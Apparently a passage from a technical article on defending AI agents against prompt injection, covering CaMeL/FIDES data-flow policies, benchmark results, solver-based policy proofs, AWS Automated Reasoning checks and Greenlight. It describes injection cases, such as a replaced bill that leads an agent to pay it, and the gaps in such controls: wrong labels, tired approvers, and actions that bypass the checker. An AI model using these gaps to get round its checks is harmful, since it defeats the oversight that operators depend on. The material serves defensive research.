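An agent that refuses every request would satisfy all of these guarantees. Researchers therefore also measure how many tasks a protected agent still completes, most often on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve simulated office software, Slack messages, banking and travel bookings. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's hidden instruction and records whether the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

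Costa and colleagues ran several designs with the model GPT-4o. They checked the recorded attacks by hand and removed those that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. The task figures here are plain averages over the four environments, without attacks:

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no defence | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
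| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The best purely statistical defence tested, in which the model discards unneeded tools before it starts, still let 20 attacks through. The policies stopped all attacks but halved the usefulness of the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data from the planning model recovered some of that loss, because the model could keep working without the data influencing its decisions. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with policies doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points.

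Costa and colleagues got these zeros after labelling a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company setting up an agent won't know in advance where attacks will appear. The zeros therefore show that the software enforces its policies when the labels are right, but they don't show how often real labels would be wrong.

A model can also have a measured attack success rate of zero without any guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 test cases on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The average over five models was 12.9%. It fell to 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and to 0.0% with the multi-agent extension.

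On this benchmark, undefended GPT-5.5 looks as safe as GPT-5.5 behind the extended CaMeL. By the rule of three, 949 tests without a successful attack bound the success rate at about 0.3% in both cases, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model tested. The guarantee about steps also applies to attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided the interpreter works correctly.

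### Which tests put the policies to work

Garby and colleagues looked more closely at the banking part of AgentDojo, where 16 tasks and 9 attacks make 144 pairs. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call, so writing the plan in advance is normally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 test the rules about data.

When CaMeL ran with the model MiMo-v2.5, 4 attacks succeeded in 382 completed runs with its policies off, and none succeeded in 357 with them on. Turning the policies on also lowered the number of tasks completed when there was no attack from 34 of 48 to 18. That is a large loss for stopping four attacks, and the case for accepting it depends on whether the policies stop attacks outside the benchmark.

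Garby and colleagues' LLMbda agent, with its checks always on, completed 65 to 75% of the tasks, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The runs include three repetitions of every pair, but repeating a pair adds little evidence about new attacks, so they calculate their confidence intervals from the number of pairs. A perfect record on the 47 harder pairs shows only that the agent resists at least 92.4% of such attacks.

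Part of the lost usefulness is unavoidable. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a shared to-do list, the right steps are in the untrusted data, so no planner can write them down beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes such tasks as unsolvable with the two-model design. Costa and colleagues count 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on data the agent has yet to read. A single figure for the usefulness lost to a permission checker is therefore not very informative unless the mix of tasks is also given.

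The rest of the loss comes from models that write poor plans, and this part is shrinking. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. The multi-agent extension lowered the success rate of those two by less than one additional point.

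### Permitted flows and wrong answers

Data-flow rules restrict where data may go and what it may influence, but they don't test whether the data is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and someone has replaced the bill with a false one. The agent opens the right file and makes one payment, as the user asked. The false bill has the same labels a genuine one would have, so a checker that would allow payment of the genuine bill must also allow this payment.

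Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent were of this kind. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked them, but also every legitimate payment that depends on a file. Garby and colleagues found similar leftover cases in other systems' published results and reasonably conclude that this is a limit of the whole method rather than a flaw in one design.

An agent can also give a wrong answer without an attacker. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. Costa and colleagues report that the model judged a large payment suspicious without querying the descriptions, and changed the password. The agent broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

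Permitted flows can also do harm. An agent that is allowed to email the finance team can send it a false summary or an insulting message, and the policy will permit either. Limiting this harm requires checking content, which reintroduces the error rates of learned detectors.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to search every path through them. A rule against emailing untrusted recipients becomes

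$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send email} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". The plan for the budget request breaks this rule because the address comes from the reading model. The model checker returns the offending path, and the planning model can use it to write a better plan.

CaMeLoT also handles rules about a whole task, for example that the agent must resolve or escalate every open security incident before it finishes. CaMeL has no natural way to express such a rule because it checks one call at a time. To keep the search finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times. This can make it reject safe plans, but it doesn't make it miss violations inside loops. CaMeL still checks rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, at run time. Users can also state a rule in ordinary language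 and have a language model translate it into logic, but the translation may be wrong.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted design keeps the advance plan but adds no policies on data. It restricts how the agent may call the reading model and adds redundant checks inside that model. It still guarantees the set of possible steps, but how well it protects the data must be measured.

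### Proving what a permission change allows

An agent that works for days will often need permissions that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's OpenShell software runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a supervisor program outside it. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor checks outgoing requests against a policy and can allow an agent to read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps real passwords out of the agent's reach. When an agent needs a wider policy, someone has to work out what the change would allow, which people can't do reliably for many agents with long lists of rules.

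Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes how NVIDIA uses a prover for this. The prover translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. A basic check is containment, which asks whether a new policy stays within a given limit. If $N(r)$ means that the new policy allows request $r$, and $L(r)$ means that the limit allows it, the solver looks for a request with

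$$N(r) \wedge \neg L(r).$$

If no such request exists, the new policy stays within the limit for every possible request.

Suppose the limit lets an agent write only to a company's test site, and the new policy lets it write to any site whose name begins with "test". Trying the policy on the test site would not reveal the problem, but the solver could return a request to write to "testimonials", the company's public site for customer reviews.

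Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a similar framework, also built on Z3, for policies in the company's Common Expression Language. It argues for proofs on the grounds that an AI writing a policy may fit it to the existing tests, and the policy may then fail on other inputs. In November, NVIDIA chose Cedar as the new policy language for OpenShell. Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026) gives as one reason that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine the result.

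These proofs are about the text of a policy, so they don't show that the limit was sensible or that the supervisor enforces it. The record of other verified software suggests looking for faults where the proofs stop. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves general properties of its policy engine in Lean but only tests the part that works out what each command does. The paper reports false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two benchmarks.

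### Wrong rules, tired users and unseen actions

A policy can be wrong because its labels are wrong. Costa and colleagues take the permitted readers of an email to be its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely, which would make the label too strict. A label that is too permissive is more dangerous. If a company marks a shared folder as trusted and outside contractors can write to it, an agent will treat their text as trustworthy, even though every theorem about the labels still holds.

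When a rule blocks something useful, the system can ask the user. *PACE* (2026) describes a design called RTBAS that does this whenever its automatic screening can't settle a case. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one of those questions a year results from an attack, so the user sees 7,299 harmless questions for every harmful one. A user who has learned to approve 99% of them without reading will miss the attack at least about 99% of the time, which is the user's probability of failure on demand as a safety channel. The agent's formal guarantee doesn't include the user.

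A checker also can't stop an action that bypasses it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that tracking where data came from doesn't automatically control every way out of the system. One component may also discard information that the next one needs for its decision. PACE tries to make coverage explicit. It uses a graph of the agent's execution to derive a set of connections that separates one side of the graph from the other, and it requires an actual check at each connection.

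That only helps with connections that are in the graph. Costa and colleagues exclude signals such as request timing and network packet length from their model. Even an ordinary web search can have effects visible to outsiders, since the visit may show up in the website's statistics.

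## Language-model answers checked by a logic solver

A permission checker can stop an agent from sending a document to a stranger, but it can't tell whether the agent's answers are true. In August 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released Automated Reasoning checks, a tool for checking a chatbot's answers to questions that a written policy settles. The tool translates the policy and the answer into logic, and a solver works out whether the answer follows from the policy. An airline might use it to check what its chatbot tells customers about refunds.

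The solver is exact, but language models translate the text into the formulas it checks. Each verdict therefore combines a proof about the formulas with a statistical claim that they mean the same as the text.

### From a written policy to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. A language model reads the policy in pieces and turns each piece into variables and rules. The tool combines the pieces and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Experts can review the rules before anyone uses them.

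Suppose a company's policy says: "Employees may take parental leave after 12 months of continuous service, once they have submitted form HR-101." The rule might become

$$\text{eligible} \Leftrightarrow (\text{tenureMonths} \ge 12 \,\wedge\, \text{formSubmitted}).$$

When an employee asks a question and the chatbot answers, language models translate the exchange into a premise $P$ (the facts given) and a conclusion $C$ (the claim that should follow from them). The solver Z3 looks for cases in which the policy's rules $M$ and the premise $P$ are true but $C$ is false, and for cases in which all three are true. If there are none of the first kind, the conclusion follows and the answer is valid. If there are none of the second kind, the answer contradicts the policy. If both kinds exist, the policy and the stated facts don't settle the question.

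| Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "You have 18 months of continuous service and have submitted the form, so you qualify." | Valid |
| "You have only three months of service, but you qualify." | Invalid |
| "You have two years of continuous service, so you qualify." | Undetermined, because the form is missing |

The tool first checks that the rules don't contradict the premise, since anything follows from a contradiction.

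A solver can catch errors that language models miss. In an example from the paper, a park charges seniors $37.50 in the low season, less 40%, plus a $10 fee and 10% tax, which comes to $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough to get in. Two Claude models agreed with the chatbot, but the solver found that the senior could afford admission by buying credits, which the park sells at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, but a senior who buys 15 of them pays $35.34 in total.

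Even in this example, the result depends on the translation into logic. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which the tool translated as the amount the visitor actually spends. If the park instead taxed the full admission fee, including the part covered by credits, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot's answer would be correct.

### A valid proof of a wrong answer

Suppose an employee writes, "I worked here for eight months, left, and came back six months ago. I've submitted the form. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot says yes. The policy requires continuous service, so the correct premise is tenureMonths = 6, and given that premise the solver would reject the answer.

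But AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes its sample variable tenureMonths as the number of months the employee has worked. A model following that description would add eight and six and write tenureMonths = 14. Since 14 is more than 12, the solver would validly prove from that value that the employee is eligible, and the tool would approve a wrong answer because of a mistake made before the solver started.

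The fix is to describe the variable as months of unbroken service up to today. AWS calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

People also tend to blur "if" and "only if" in ordinary language. Someone who writes "employees with a year of service get parental leave" usually means that other employees don't. Translated literally, the sentence means only that a year is enough. It doesn't exclude other ways to qualify, so the answer about three months of service would be undetermined instead of invalid.

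### Tests on altered answers

Bayless and colleagues tested the tool on ConditionalQA, an existing set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They kept the right answers and made wrong ones by deleting a necessary condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory conditions. They also included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. Nobody corrected the tool's rules before the test.

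The tool judged 522 answers three times each, or 1,566 decisions in all. It approved 163 of the 1,047 right answers (15.6%) and 13 of the 519 wrong ones (2.5%). In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues repeated the test with 563 answers and compared several other methods, including language models that judge the answer directly:

| Method | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were right |
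|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Solver, three agreeing translations | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Language-model judge, three agreeing verdicts | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

The solver with three agreeing translations approved the fewest wrong answers of these four. But the single judge with extended reasoning approved nearly four times as many right answers, and its approvals were almost as reliable.

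The ten wrong approvals are also less precise evidence than 558 independent decisions would provide, because the decisions cover only 186 different wrong answers, each appearing three times. The ten approvals involve at least four of these answers. If they involve exactly four, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of such answers that the tool approves at least once in three tries is about 5%. An and colleagues add that answers altered by a fixed recipe may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes.

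### What the 99% is a percentage of

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) has a similar figure in its title. In the published tests, the tool recognised about 15% of correct answers, though many readers would take the advertised figure to mean that it recognises 99% of them. It failed to approve so many correct answers that only about 42% of its decisions were right overall.

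In the ConditionalQA tests, the tool's only result above 99% is for a measure that the researchers call soundness:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}.$$

The tool made 13 wrong approvals in 1,566 decisions, a soundness of 99.2%. In the later version, it made 10 in 1,689, a soundness of 99.4%, which is probably the advertised figure. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, so the term "soundness" suggests a stronger guarantee than the tool gives.

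The denominator includes every answer the tool declined to approve, so a tool can score well by approving very few. A tool that approved 1% of answers at random would approve five or six of the 558 wrong ones. Its soundness would be 99.7%, higher than Amazon's, although a third of its approvals would be wrong.

To see how much the denominator matters, suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and a checker approves 60% of the right ones, or 5,700. "99%" could then mean any of the following:

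| Meaning of "99%" | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| The checker stops 99% of wrong answers | 5 | 5,705 |
| 99% of approved answers are right | 57 or 58 | About 5,758 |
| Soundness is 99% | 100 | 5,800 |

The number of errors that reach users differs by a factor of 20. In all three cases, 3,800 right answers go unapproved.

An and colleagues defend their choice of measure by saying that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That probability is useful to a company estimating its complaints, but someone who has just received an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which was about one in 18 in the later test. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure rewards a tool for abstaining, and they report it alongside the share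 of right answers that were approved.

The one-in-18 figure also depends on the test set, in which a third of the answers were wrong. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and the tool approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, it would approve about 1,420 right answers and 9 wrong ones out of 10,000, so more than 99% of its approvals would be right. If half the answers were wrong, 89% of its approvals would be right. A company therefore has to know its chatbot's error rate before it can say how far to trust an approval.

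When the tool doesn't approve an answer, it reports what is missing so that a language model can try again. On customer policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to pass. After up to ten rounds on ConditionalQA, the tool had approved an answer to one of the 14 questions that the documents don't answer, compared with nine for the judge with three verdicts.

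### When all the translations are wrong

To reduce translation errors, the tool uses three language models to translate each answer. The solver then checks whether the translations mean the same thing, even if the formulas look different. By default, the tool gives a verdict only if all three agree. Otherwise it reports that the text is ambiguous.

In the later test, the tool approved 27 of 558 wrong answers (4.8%) when it used a single translation. When it used three, all three failed on the same answer in ten cases. If each translation had failed independently at the 4.8% rate, all three would have failed together on about one in 9,000 wrong answers, and the test would probably have contained no such case.

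As with reactor channels and separately written programs, the models' failures are not independent when some inputs are hard for all of them. The models also share the same question, variable descriptions and policy rules. In the leave example, all three would probably follow the variable description and write 14 months. An error in the policy rule would remain even if all three translated the answer perfectly.

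Requiring agreement also removed many correct approvals. In the 2025 test, it cut wrong approvals from 22 to 13 and correct ones from 332 to 163. Soundness rose from 98.6% to 99.2%, mostly because there were fewer approvals overall. The share of approvals that were correct fell slightly, from 93.8% to 92.6%. That share rose in the later test, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) check translations from English into logic by translating them back. A language model turns a sentence into logic, turns the result back into English and then translates that English into logic again. A formal tool tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, the rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as those that passed,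 according to an automatic comparison. The test is therefore informative, but it can miss errors in the first translation. If that translation drops the word "continuous", the English version made from it won't contain the word either, and the two formulas will match.

Disagreement between translations is easier to interpret than agreement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats conflicting translations of one requirement as a sign that the requirement itself is ambiguous. Someone with authority over the text then has to decide what it means.

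### People who check the rules

Bayless and colleagues tried this with Ryanair's refund policy. The policy offers a possible refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who fly anyway can claim it. Translating the policy more times can't settle that, because only the airline can say what it intended.

The solver helped the reviewers find contradictions. One sentence in the policy says that if a flight operated, anyone who didn't travel on it can't get a refund. A later section grants a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. The language model had translated both as rules without exceptions, so a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The tool reported the case as impossible and identified the two rules.

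The review took several person-hours. Before the review, the tool approved 11 of 44 right answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, for a soundness of 100%. But with only 18 wrong answers tested, this result supports only the claim that the tool approves fewer than about 15% of wrong answers. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new to them.

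Longer policies are much harder to review. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. The tool can show rules in structured English and generate test cases, but reviewers still have to notice when a rule differs from what the policy's writers meant.

### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which applies automated reasoning to agents' tool calls. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argued for it with a calculation quoted by Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. An agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. (The exact figure is 37%, if errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one.)

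According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), Greenlight uses a language model to draft rules for an AI agent from materials a company chooses, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. It then uses automated reasoning to find rules that conflict and routes by which the agent could reach resources it shouldn't. Before staff approve a proposed rule, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A gateway outside the agent blocks everything the approved rules don't permit.

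In an example from AWS's guide to this gateway, an agent asks to refund $450 on order 12345. The gateway receives the order number and the amount as separate, named fields. It checks that the user is the refund agent and that the amount is below $500, then allows the call. This step doesn't need a language model, because the call is already in a form that can be checked with logic. Greenlight uses statistical translation only when someone drafts or changes the rules, whereas Automated Reasoning checks uses it for every answer.

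Greenlight can also check sequences of tool calls. An agent that refunds $450 twice on the same order stays under the $500 limit each time but pays out $900. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) says that the solver works through every sequence in which an agent could call its tools and looks for one that breaks a rule. It could find the double refund only if the company had a rule limiting the total refunded on each order.

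In its press release *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, AWS promises that agents will always stay within their set boundaries. The proofs support this only under certain assumptions, which the analyst says AWS documents frankly. Greenlight assumes that tool reports are correct, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the rules treat the customer as verified. A rule about payments to "Acme Ltd" doesn't cover "ACME Limited". The permissions analysis covers only the gateway that the company names, so it doesn't rule out the agent reaching another one. Some checks also end without a result.

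The most important assumption is that the rules match the company's intentions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a language model translating a policy may leave out a clause, add a rule the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. A bad rule in Greenlight affects every call it covers, perhaps thousands a day, whereas a bad translation of an answer in Automated Reasoning checks affects only that answer. But the rule behaves the same way each time, so one well-chosen test can expose the mistake, and people can correct it before the agent starts work.

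Human approval is reliable only if reviewers understand what the rules permit. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to cloud access-control policies. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of the time with a tool that worked out which requests a policy allowed and described them in readable form. Staff who approve Greenlight's drafts probably need similar help, especially when a rule looks sensible but permits more than they expect.

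Greenlight doesn't make the agent more accurate, so the agent's chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly hardly changes. A blocked mistake does no damage, but the task may remain unfinished. Mistakes that the rules permit still go through, such as a $450 refund on the wrong order. If the rules stopped 90% of an agent's mistakes, 0.01% of steps would still let a mistake through, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps would be about 10%. A company can estimate the percentage stopped only by sampling the agent's mistakes and counting how many its rules stop.
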